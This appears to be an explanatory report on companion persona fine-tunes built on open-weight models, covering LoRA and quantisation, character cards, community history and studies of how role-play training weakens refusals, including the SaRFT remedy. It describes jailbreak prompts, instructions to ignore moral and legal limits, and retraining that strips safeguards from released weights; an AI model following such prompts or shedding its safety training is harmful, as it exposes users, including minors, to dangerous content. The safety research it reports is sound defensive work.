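# Companion personas built on open-weight models, and the limits of upstream safeguards

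## What is a companion persona fine-tune?

A companion persona fine-tune is a language model that someone has trained further to play a character, typically the user's friend, confidant or romantic partner. The person or company doing the extra training usually starts from a model that another organisation has trained and put on the internet.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a piece of text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. When somebody builds on an open-weight model, it is called the source model, and the organisation that trained and released it is the original developer. Any protection the original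 developer puts in place, from training methods to licence terms, is an upstream safeguard. Other people or organisations, often several, then handle the weights, and each can change what the end user encounters.

### How a model gets its behaviour

The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, which gradually adjusts a model's weights to make it better at predicting text from an enormous dataset. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning with less compute by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, the leading models now have more than a trillion parameters and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. After pretraining, a model can continue text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or maintain a particular persona.

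In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example conversations, far less text than pretraining needs, and trains the model to reproduce the replies in them. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation, a popular form, trains the model directly on these pairs, without a separate scoring model.

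Safety training uses these same methods, with examples and comparisons in which the good reply to a harmful request is a refusal or an answer that steers the person towards help. The resulting behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's other behaviour, so later training can weaken it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove.

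### Why the work is cheap

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the computer must hold both the weights and running records of how each one is changing. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement for a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 gigabytes (GB) of graphics-processor memory. A high-end consumer graphics card has a few dozen GB at most.

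Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original weights frozen and trained a small add-on, an adapter, beside them. A model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. For a weight matrix W, the adapted version is

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, r (the rank) is their shared narrow dimension, and α is a constant that scales the change. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the source model's behaviour. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, B has 4,096 × 16 entries and A has 16 × 4,096, which makes 131,072 trainable parameters, or 0.78% of the original.

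Adapters also take less storage. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for one customised version from 350 GB to 35 megabytes (MB) by adapting only some matrices at a very low rank. A hundred customised versions would need about 354 GB, including the one shared copy of GPT-3, compared with 35,000 GB for a hundred full copies. The maker of an adapter can also add BA into W permanently and publish an ordinary-looking model that runs no slower than the original.

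Even such a small change can be enough to remake a model's manner. Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, two widely used open-weight families. On small and medium datasets, the adapters generally did equally well. They did worse when the dataset exceeded what the adapter could store, but character datasets are seldom that large. In some tests they also did worse when each training step used a large batch of examples, even with a small dataset, but both methods worked best with small batches anyway. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing those results, reports that training an adapter takes about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

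Quantisation reduces the remaining memory use by storing each weight with fewer bits. The software splits the weights into blocks, scales each block by its largest value, and rounds every number to one of a few levels; four bits allow sixteen. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 GB at 16 bits each and 4 GB at 4 bits, plus some working memory for the conversation. In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues combined the two techniques by training a 16-bit adapter through a frozen 4-bit copy of the model, which cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model to below 48 GB. They trained their second-best chatbot in under 12 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The method is still in use; *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it on one commodity card.

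Model merging needs no training. In its simplest form, a program averages the corresponding weights of two models. This would ruin two unrelated models, but Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that fine-tunes of the same source model stay close together, and their corresponding weights still serve the same function. The usual tool, MergeKit, runs on ordinary processors, and *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) reports that people have used it to create thousands of merged models. A hobbyist can therefore combine a role-play fine-tune with a fiction-writing one without any training data.

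A single fine-tune can lead to many derivative versions. Allura, a hobbyist group, made *Nemo 12b RP Ink* by training a rank-16 adapter on Mistral Nemo Instruct, a 12-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, with two passes through the training data. The group discloses only that the data is "the worst mix of data you've ever seen". The download page lists eight merges and eleven quantised versions derived from the fine-tune.

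### Personas in the prompt and personas in the weights

A model can play a character without any of this. The prompt, the text that a model receives before it replies, can simply describe the character, and *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) calls this the predominant approach. Hobbyists package such descriptions as character cards. SillyTavern, a free program for chatting with characters, is a front end, meaning that it displays the conversation but must connect to a separate language model, on the same computer or elsewhere. SillyTavern's *Character Design* lists the contents of a card as a name, a description, a personality summary, a scenario, an opening message and sample dialogue. The program sends the first four with every request, but by default it drops the sample dialogue once the chat history needs the room.

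A persona can also be trained into a model's weights. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained eleven personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones, into three small open-weight models. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements of character. A larger model answered prompts in that character, and preference tuning trained the small model to favour those answers over its own. The small model then wrote 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or conversed with itself, and a final round of supervised fine-tuning used these transcripts. All the training used adapters.

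To test how robust the personas were, Maiya and colleagues told the models in eight different ways to drop any act, and had a classifier guess the persona from the reply. Personas that existed only in a prompt often reverted to the standard helpful assistant, while the trained ones were the most robust on average. An automated judge also found the trained characters more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but in only 57% for Google's Gemma, which is barely above chance given the margin of error. All three models were small, and no human raters checked the judge. In one example, the sarcastic, caring and casual versions of Llama each declined, in their own voice, to say where to buy steroids, so training a model to adopt a new character does not necessarily remove its refusals.

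Most companions combine the two methods. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that fine-tuning is highly effective but requires new training for each persona, while a prompt requires no training and takes up space in the conversation. Hobbyists therefore use the fine-tune for general skill at playing characters and the card to define the character, so many "companion fine-tunes" contain no particular companion. The notes to *Ministral 3 14B writer sft rp v3*, a role-play fine-tune, recommend a card of about 1,000 tokens and warn that the model often fails when it has no context to work from.

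### Role-play fine-tunes, uncensored models and companion services

Role-play fine-tunes, uncensored models and companion services are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A role-play fine-tune is meant to play characters better, whether or not this changes what it refuses. An uncensored model is one whose safety training someone has deliberately weakened or removed. It may have no character, since many users want a blunt assistant. A companion service is an app or website that offers a continuing relationship with an AI character. It may run a role-play fine-tune, an uncensored model, or a conventional commercial model with a well-written prompt.

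These categories do overlap, though, to varying degrees. The page for *Fiendish LLAMA 3B*, a role-play fine-tune, advertises low refusals and "total freedom" in role-play, but rates the model 4.5 on a scale where 10 means completely uncensored. The overlap can also depend on the starting model. Featherless' *Qwen3.5 4B MiniFantasy* (2026), a listing by an inference provider (a company that runs models on its servers and sells access), describes a role-play fine-tune for SillyTavern-style cards. Its maker started from another person's altered copy of the original Qwen release, so the fine-tune inherited any change to refusals in that copy.

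### A small example with its records intact

Few hobbyists document their work as fully as Felladrin, who developed Minueza-3-95M-RP. The model is a demonstration with only 94.7 million parameters, while role-players normally use models with 7 billion or more. Its model card, the description that accompanies a download, lists three stages.

| Stage | Material | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, code, mathematics, educational pages | 1.95 billion |
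| Continued pretraining | Role-play logs (37%), fiction (39%), educational text (24%) | 123 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16,093 conversations, 7,093 of them role-play logs | 9 million |

Felladrin reports in *Minueza 3 95M Base* that pretraining took about 24.5 days on a single chip of a kind sold for laptops and small desktops. At the same speed, about 900 tokens a second, the second stage would take about 38 hours and the third less than three. For the last stage, Felladrin rearranged each role-play log so that the character description became the system message, the slot at the top of a prompt that holds standing instructions. This trained the model to take on whatever persona appears there. General ability barely changed, with a combined benchmark score going from 10.67 to 10.77, well within the margin of error.

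The role-play logs came from PIPPA, a public dataset of 25,940 conversations with 1,254 personas. Volunteers exported their own chats from Character.AI, a companion service, and Gosling and Dale (*PIPPA*, 2023) collected them to train Pygmalion, an early series of open role-play models. Half of the conversations have ten turns or fewer, and the longest has 11,491. Felladrin filtered the logs for length and formatting but not for content, and warns that the model can produce adult and violent material unprompted. None of the three stages is safety training, and the role-play stages didn't remove any, because the same developer built the base model without it.

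The finished file is 380 MB at full precision, 102 MB at 8 bits and 55 MB at 4 bits, small enough for a phone or a browser tab. In tests on the base model, Felladrin could not tell the 8-bit copy from the original, while the 4-bit copy was 7.4% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. The finished model often gives two different personas the same voice, and it loses track of the conversation within a few exchanges.

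Fine-tuning a published model is more common than training one from scratch. Felladrin made *LittleLamb 293M RP* by fine-tuning someone else's model. LittleLamb breaks character to be helpful, a behavior probably left over from the original model.

### From source model to phone

Juno is an invented example of a companion, a late-night radio host who is always glad to hear from her listener. The original developer releases an 8-billion-parameter chat model with safety training. A hobbyist trains a rank-16 adapter on role-play logs, merges it into the model's weights and uploads the result to a model host, a site such as Hugging Face where people download model files. A volunteer then compresses the model to a 4-bit file of about 4 GB, all before anyone has written Juno's character.

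Two versions of a persona called Juno can run on the same fine-tune. One user downloads the model file to a home computer, writes a Juno card in SillyTavern and chats with her there. A small company rents the fine-tune from an inference provider, puts its own description of Juno into a hidden prompt, and sells her as a phone app. The app's customers see a name, a portrait and messages, but probably can't find out which source model produced the messages.

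| Step | Who controls it | What an upstream safeguard could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | Original developer | Training data, safety training, licence, the decision to release |
| Fine-tune | Hobbyist or company that trains it | What the model never learned; how much retraining it takes to undo refusals |
| Model host | The host, through its own rules | Licence terms, as grounds for a complaint |
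| Front end on a home computer | The user | Only behaviour that survived in the weights |
| Companion service | The service and its inference provider | Surviving behaviour; licence terms; any separate filter the service chooses to install |
| App on a phone | The service, the app store, payment companies | Nothing directly |

The original developer loses some control over a model once it releases the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune these two open-weight models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. It also says that businesses may have to rebuild the safeguards that surround the models in OpenAI's own products. For example, a filter that scans messages separately from the model is not included with the weights, so Juno's company would have to supply one.

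An open-weight model's licence terms formally carry over to its fine-tunes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, despite a licence that prohibited it, as evidence that such terms give little practical security once the weights are public. The terms probably constrain a company with a bank account and an app store listing more than an anonymous uploader.

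The remaining protections are inside the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers have begun to filter harmful material out of training data and to train models to resist tampering, but that retraining on harmful examples can still disable safeguards and their strength against real attacks is uncertain. It gives the example of gpt-oss. OpenAI tried to retrain the larger gpt-oss model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and found that it stayed below the company's danger threshold. That result is weak evidence of how Juno would answer a lonely fifteen-year-old.

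Some versions of Juno would run on the user's own device, without an online service. *Fiendish LLAMA 3B* already comes in a file for phone processors. The original developer's corrections reach such a model only if the user downloads a new file.

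## Who makes and uses these models?

Volunteers made the first role-play fine-tunes, often after disputes with commercial story and character services over content filters. Companies then found that people would pay for similar products. Makers now range from hobbyists who write characters for fun to Chinese AI laboratories that train role-play models. Much role-play runs on general-purpose models.

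### Disputes over filters

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. In early 2021 its developer, Latitude, was using OpenAI's models when it discovered that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude's later account, OpenAI prohibited such content and let Latitude choose between building a filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude built its own filter.

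The filter worked badly. One player complained in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* that it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, right after the player typed a swear word, and had stopped the player, in the role of a mother, from hugging her children goodbye. A WIRED report in the AI Incident Database mentions players who couldn't refer to an "8-year-old laptop". Latitude also banned some players for text they hadn't written. It had fine-tuned the game's model on data containing unsafe material and later found that OpenAI's base model had the same problem, so the game could produce forbidden content by itself.

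Players also objected to the company reading their stories. Latitude's staff reviewed flagged stories and might read a player's other stories if a flag looked correct. A security researcher who had found a way into the game's data estimated that about a third of all stories were sexually explicit. In May 2021, around 100 extracts appeared on the forum 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor labelling data for OpenAI, including AI Dungeon text that Latitude had not known about or agreed to share. Latitude ended manual review that August.

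Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's announcement that it would send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to its own models instead. The filter therefore stopped constraining AI Dungeon once Latitude had a second model to use. Under its current policy, AI Dungeon doesn't moderate unpublished single-player stories, though it still filters the AI's output for content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children.

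A competitor, NovelAI, opened in late April 2021, during the dispute. It trained its own models, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* promises "an unprecedented level of freedom". CoreWeave, which was advertising its role as NovelAI's supplier of computing power, reported that NovelAI had 40,000 registered users within three months.

### The first volunteer models

KoboldAI, a volunteer community for AI-assisted writing, published one of the early adult fine-tunes, *OPT-13B-Erebus*, in September 2022. It was based on Meta's 13-billion-parameter OPT model. KoboldAI lists six collections of adult stories as training data, and it kept only the highly rated stories from two of the source websites. Erebus was designed to write fiction, not to hold a conversation.

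Character.AI, which launched in the same month, let people chat with characters but blocked sexual content. The petition *Make Character AI filter free* (January 2023) drew 2,155 signatures, and PiunikaWeb's *Character AI NSFW toggle could eventually become a premium perk* reports that another passed 20,000 in three months. The company answered that it would never support pornography, but conceded that its characters were too uniform and that villains "should not always be calm and polite".

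Some users were already building a replacement for Character.AI. According to Gosling and Dale, work on PIPPA, the chat collection behind Pygmalion, began in December 2022. Volunteers copied their Character.AI chats with a browser script until changes to the website broke it. The most common character labels were anime, fantasy and action, which Gosling and Dale attribute to the community's tastes.

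PygmalionAI uploaded the first files of *Pygmalion 6B*, a 6-billion-parameter model built from the research group EleutherAI's GPT-J, on 7 January 2023. According to the model card, the developers trained it with 56 MB of dialogue, some of it partly machine-generated, on four data-centre graphics cards. The model card also warns that the model is unsuitable for minors and will sometimes produce explicit content.

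OPT and GPT-J were pretrained models without safety training, so the makers of Erebus and Pygmalion had no refusals to remove. Refusals became a problem later, when hobbyists began to fine-tune chat models that the original developers had trained to refuse.

### Character cards, SillyTavern and Chub

In February 2023, volunteers copied the code of an existing front end, TavernAI, and developed it separately as SillyTavern. More than 300 people have since contributed, and the project doesn't accept donations. The program runs on almost any computer, but the project recommends a graphics card with at least 6 GB of memory for anyone who also wants to run the language model at home.

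Chub, short for Character Hub, opened in March 2023 as a library of character cards, which were ordinary picture files with the character's text stored in their metadata. For 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models' Repressed Sexuality*, published later that year, a reporter downloaded a picture of an anthropomorphic train, opened it in SillyTavern, connected the program to one of OpenAI's models and started to chat. The site already had thousands of characters and hundreds of "lorebooks", files that add background about a fictional world.

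The same card works with almost any model. If a model host deletes a fine-tune, Juno's card can run on another model the same evening. If Chub deletes the card, every existing copy still works. A measure that targets only the model or only the card is therefore unlikely to remove the character.

At that time many enthusiasts preferred closed commercial models. One card maker told 404 Media that these models were "Gods of RP", while another complained that local models took ten times the effort. Enthusiasts reached the commercial models through paid developer access and used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The companies banned repeat offenders, and OpenAI sent a cease-and-desist letter to Janitor AI, a role-play site, which then had to host its own model.

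Meta's open-weight Llama models gave these sites an alternative. Meta released the first Llama to selected researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked it in March. Its successor, Llama 2, permitted commercial use. Weiss and Sternlicht interviewed 18 developers and founders for *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (2024), and most of those building uncensored bots described Llama as integral to their work. The founders of eight services, including Chub and Janitor AI, said they used it or had used it in the past. Chub's founder, who goes by Lore, had started the site because of Character.AI's restrictions. In July 2023 he added a paid chat service running on Llama 2, from $5 a month, and by January 2024 he reported more than $1 million in annualised revenue.

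### Why people take part

Many role-players want more control over a story than a commercial service allows. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts and Character.AI's character descriptions, distinguishes intimate role-play, which centers on the relationship, from narrative exploration, where the model acts more like a co-author. Filters can spoil both. One Character.AI user complained that a character from a fighting game would no longer fight. Shiso Fox, who makes character cards, thought that the way companies train models on human feedback makes them passive and deferential, and that a good card corrects this by giving the character a direction of its own.

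Sex is a large part of the appeal. Card makers told 404 Media that chatbots let people explore desires they would be embarrassed to raise with a partner. Two AI Dungeon players told Vice that they used explicit stories therapeutically, one of them to deal with childhood sexual abuse. Some of the demand is for material that sexualises children. Weiss and Sternlicht found more than 500 such scenarios on Chub, and Lore told them that he didn't moderate the prompts users submitted.

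Privacy is a strong reason to run a model at home, but a poor reason to move from a large service to a small one. For The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), the reporter Effie Webb interviewed four people who had built companion or role-play sites. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, can read every conversation on it, although the site tells users that it encrypts them. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, had read many of his users' chats and found them "quite disturbing".

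Price matters too. Seewa AI allows ten free messages a day and then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month, while running a model on a home computer costs only the hardware and electricity. People without a suitable graphics card look for free online access. *Sukino's Findings*, a regularly updated index for role-players, recommended the chipmaker Nvidia's free access to DeepSeek V3.2 in December 2025, and to GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5 the following month. All three are general-purpose open-weight models.

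Others fear that a company will change a character they are attached to, a risk that running a model at home avoids. In 2023, the companion app Replika tightened its filter on erotic role-play. 404 Media's *'No Bot is Themselves Anymore'* reports that many users went into crisis when characters they had known for months or years began to reject them. In June 2024, Character.AI users reported that their characters had become forgetful and interchangeable. The company denied making major changes but said that some users might have been using a test version.

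It is less clear how many people switch to open-weight models for this reason. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model that some users treated as a companion. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced it as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, temporarily restored it for paying users after protests, and announced its retirement in early 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, found relatively few stories of people moving their companion elsewhere. Most protesters saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's system, so they would not have considered a copy of its personality on another model the same companion.

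Age limits have given small services another source of customers. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). Dennis Colley, who runs the small service HereHaven, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he was trying to capitalise on people leaving Character.AI, and said his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Luong found his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and says that OpenCharacter now has 100,000. He designed it to let users connect models of their choice, including open-weight ones without safety guardrails. These are the developers' own figures, and they don't show how many users came because of an age limit.

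### What the usage figures measure

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of role-play traffic, analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. The records came from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to hundreds of open-weight and closed models. OpenRouter produced the study with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that had led a $150 million investment in Character.AI.

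Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, and programming 15–20%. Open-weight models handled roughly a third of all OpenRouter traffic by late 2025, so role-play on them was perhaps a sixth of the total. Closed models' share of role-play tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late 2025, so the open-weight share rose from about 30% to 58%. The Chinese models' portion of that 58% is uncertain. The study's text gives non-Chinese open-weight models 43% of role-play traffic, which leaves 15% for Chinese ones, but a chart caption describes the two groups as roughly equal.

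Aubakirova and colleagues never saw the conversations. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from users who had agreed to this in return for lower prices. The labels go back only to May 2025. The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, a serious limitation for role-play because a character card normally comes first. If Juno's card is 1,000 tokens long, or about 4,000 characters, the classifier would probably process a quarter of the card and none of the conversation, so her listener could move from small talk to sex or suicide without affecting the label.

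The role-play category is also very broad. Across open-weight and closed models together, nearly 60% of role-play tokens had the label "Roleplaying Games", 15.6% "Writers Resources" and 15.4% "Adult". No label identifies companionship, so an ongoing romance with Juno could fall under any of these, or be missed. Aubakirova and colleagues also count adult material as role-play in the PDF of their study but list it as a separate category in the web version.

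Token counts are also a poor guide to the number of users. Because the card and the chat history count again with every message, one person in a long role-play can use more tokens than many people asking short questions. Other services have very different users. ChinaTalk's July 2026 article *Chinese Labs' Latest Product?* cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of Claude.ai conversations.

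The 52% figure includes role-play on general-purpose models, so it does not measure the use of community fine-tunes. The ten developers with the most open-weight traffic all publish general-purpose models, and none is a hobbyist role-play group. DeepSeek leads with 14.37 trillion tokens, and role-play, casual chat and entertainment often account for more than two-thirds of its traffic. Google is tenth with 0.82 trillion. Much of the role-play on OpenRouter must therefore go to general models with a persona in the prompt, as Sukino's recommendations also suggest. These models still have whatever safety training their original developers gave them, although a prompt may get around it. The original developers' choices therefore influence role-play more than a count of uncensored fine-tunes would suggest.

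The data exclude models run on home computers. On OpenRouter, models with fewer than 15 billion parameters are losing share, but Aubakirova and colleagues point out that these are the models people most often run themselves, so their total use may have grown. Most of the role-play fine-tunes described so far are in this size range.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism cites a more recent estimate that 110 companion sites together receive 46–91 million visits a month from the UK alone. The estimate comes from an analysis linked to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It counts visits rather than people and doesn't show which models the sites use. According to Luong, the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on it, and the most active 1% spent three or four hours.

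Hobbyists continue to release specialised fine-tunes, but it is often unclear how much these improve on the source model. *EstopianMaid 13B*, by jwallen82980, lists five role-play models that went into the merge and describes its strengths based on user feedback. Unusually, the model card for *Himeros 27B*, an adult role-play fine-tune from 2026, says that testing so far has been qualitative and that users should treat any claimed improvement over the source model as unverified until someone has done a blind comparison.

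### Companies that build for role-play

Companies now do some of the work that hobbyists started. Character.AI originally trained its own models from scratch. It later announced, in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that it would use other developers' models more and put more resources into post-training. A large companion service can therefore depend on another organisation's model, as the fictional company behind Juno does.

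In China, some developers of leading models work on role-play themselves. MiniMax ran a character-chat business before it became known for its models, and its companion app, called Xingye in China and Talkie abroad, is still its largest source of revenue. In January 2026 it introduced M2-her, a model designed for role-play. The company's engineers had found good role-play hard to score, because users want different things from the same character. A character who hides her feelings could answer "Do you like me?" in many acceptable ways, but a plain declaration of love would be wrong. MiniMax therefore concentrated on detecting out-of-character replies. It also built a benchmark that assesses the consistency of the fictional world, the progress of the story and the quality of the interaction.

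This approach could conflict with safety training. A companion that drops its persona to give a suicidal user a crisis line number has made a mistake by this standard, unless the developer makes an exception.

DeepSeek's interest in role-play is more recent. In April 2026 one of its researchers, Deli Chen, published role-play instructions for its new V4 model and asked hundreds of role-players on the social network Xiaohongshu for feedback. Users can put these instructions in a prompt to get a better role-play partner without fine-tuning the model. In early May the company appeared to be advertising for a product manager for "character roleplay and emotional companionship". ChinaTalk interprets this as the beginning of a product strategy, but DeepSeek didn't respond to its questions.

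For the same article, the reporter interviewed ten Chinese role-players, AI researchers and journalists. The role-players overwhelmingly preferred closed American models. People often start the hobby with free Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Doubao, but the most dedicated tend to end up using a VPN to reach Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT. The interviews show that some experienced role-players will put up with a closed model's restrictions if they like its writing, but there were too few to establish what most Chinese users do.

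SillyTavern also has a large following in China. Cohee, one of its founding developers, said in September 2025 that he knew of at least two Chinese SillyTavern communities with more than 100,000 members each. Dun, a pseudonymous writer who shares role-play prompts with thousands of followers, described SillyTavern users as the most technical group and quite separate from everyone else. She said teenagers mostly use phone apps such as Xingye and ByteDance's Maoxiang, while adults prefer less moderated websites.

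Many of the under-18s Dun met were "left-behind children", whose parents had moved away for work. Some became furious when she reminded them that their characters were fictional. She stopped writing sexual characters because she worried about her influence on children. China has regulated human-like AI services since July 2026, and some role-players expect a wider crackdown. According to ChinaTalk, when sites moderate strictly, users go to other sites or run a model themselves.

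## What does role-play fine-tuning do to a model's safety training?

Role-play fine-tuning usually makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when its maker didn't intend that. How many fewer depends on the character, the source model and the training data, and someone who sets out to remove refusals can reduce them much further. Refusals are only part of what makes a companion safe. A fine-tuned model can refuse nearly as many harmful requests as before and still become more likely to agree with a sad user's mistaken beliefs.

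### Ninety-five characters

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, measured how much role-play fine-tuning unintentionally weakens safety training. They fine-tuned 95 copies of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model with safety training, one for each English-speaking character in the public dataset RoleBench. The dataset pairs general instructions and questions about the character's life with answers in that character's voice. They then gave each model the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used safety test, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer explicitly rejected the request.

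The average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The source model failed to refuse about 8 of the 520 instructions, and the average character about 131. The models' role-play score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, improved from 19.62 to 27.32.

Refusal rates varied widely around the average, depending on the character. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.50% of harmful inputs, and the one trained as Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.70%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.90%, and the model of Queen Catherine, a dignified monarch, refused 94.00%. Juno is kind to her listener, so a model trained as her would presumably lose less of its safety training than the Gaston model did, but much romantic role-play features dangerous men.

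The characters' villainy is a plausible cause of the loss of safety, but the evidence is fairly rough. Zhao and colleagues themselves sorted the characters into positive, negative and complex, and they acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. They also don't report results for a model fine-tuned on the same questions with plain answers, so fine-tuning itself may cause some of the loss.

For example, when asked what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink, the source model warned of burns and death and advised calling the emergency services. After ordinary fine-tuning, the Gaston model gave no warning. It laughed and boasted that "no one drinks like Gaston", though it did not give dangerous instructions.

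### Three source models

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other source models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, with ten of the characters. They trained each model twice, once by updating all the weights and once with an adapter, the method most hobbyists use. The table gives average refusal rates on AdvBench.

| Source model | Before | After, all weights | After, adapter |
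|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 98.46% | 76.40% | 87.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.04% | 88.19% | 89.90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.42% | 93.12% | 85.04% |

With all weights updated, LLaMA-3 lost 22 percentage points and Gemma only 6, but with an adapter, Gemma lost the most. A developer therefore can't assume that a source model that holds up under one kind of training will hold up under another. The adapter runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, so each training step changed the trainable weights more, and the two columns differ in more than the number of weights trained. If hobbyist fine-tunes behave like the adapter runs, they would keep refusal rates of 85–90% on this test. Unfiltered role-play logs like those in PIPPA might do more damage than RoleBench.

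LLaMA-3 resisted 78.80% of jailbreak attacks before full fine-tuning and 46.10% afterwards, but Qwen and Gemma resisted slightly more than before. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gains to attacks that hide the request in a cipher or in computer code. The fine-tuned models were apparently worse at deciphering these requests, so a model can score better on a safety test because it has become less capable.

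Putting the character's profile in the system prompt, with no training, raised the role-play score from 19.62 to 21.49, about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues give no refusal rate for that prompt, so their results don't show how much a character card alone weakens safety. When the prompt also told the model to ignore moral and legal constraints, refusals on BeaverTails, another collection of harmful questions, fell from 91.40% to 63.30%. Full fine-tuning of LLaMA-3 on the ten characters, without those instructions, lowered refusals nearly as much, to 69.31%.

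### How SaRFT keeps refusals during role-play training

Zhao and colleagues also propose a remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT). It finds the training samples most likely to weaken refusals for a particular character and limits how far training can move the model on those samples.

The first stage needs no training. It runs the source model in three ways: without a system prompt (π_ref), with the character's profile (π_role), and with the profile plus instructions to ignore moral and legal limits (π_unsafe). A training sample consists of a user message x and a reply y. For each sample, SaRFT calculates how much each prompt raises or lowers the probability of the reply:

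s_role = log [π_role(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

A positive score means that the prompt makes the reply more probable. SaRFT marks a sample as risky if s_role < s_unsafe. Since both scores have the same denominator, this happens when the reply is more probable under the unsafe prompt than under the plain character prompt.

Suppose Juno's maker has two samples. In the first, a listener says hello and Juno answers that she saved a song for him. In the second, the listener has had four beers and wonders about driving home, and Juno tells him to live a little because the roads are empty. These log-probabilities are invented:

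| Juno's reply | log π_ref | log π_role | log π_unsafe | s_role | s_unsafe | Risky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The saved song | −40 | −30 | −32 | 10 | 8 | No |
| The empty roads | −42 | −36 | −33 | 6 | 9 | Yes |

Juno's profile makes both replies more likely because both sound like her. The unsafe instructions make the second reply even more likely, so SaRFT marks it as risky.

The second stage is the fine-tuning, which minimises

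L = L_CE + λL_KL

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss over all the samples, including the risky ones. It falls as the model gives higher probability to the replies in the dataset. L_KL is a Kullback–Leibler divergence computed only on the risky samples. It measures how far the probabilities of the model in training have moved from the source model's, and it is zero when they are identical. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty, and Zhao and colleagues chose it separately for each character and source model.

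Suppose λ is 0.5, L_CE is 1.8 and L_KL is 0.4, so the total loss is 2.0. An update that makes the model imitate Juno better might cut L_CE to 1.6 but raise L_KL to 1.0 by moving the model further from its original behaviour on drunk driving. Ordinary fine-tuning would favour this update because it lowers L_CE, but SaRFT would penalise it because the total loss rises to 2.1.

When all of LLaMA-3's weights were trained, the model refused 92.50% of AdvBench prompts after SaRFT, against 76.40% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its role-play score was slightly higher (26.91 against 26.62). After the same SaRFT training, Qwen refused 98.15% and Gemma 96.08%. When SaRFT was used with adapters, all three models refused about 98%, but their role-play scores were 1.1 to 1.4 points lower than after ordinary adapter training. In SaRFT's version of the bleach exchange, Gaston stays in character, calls the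 idea ridiculous and says that bleach would be extremely dangerous.

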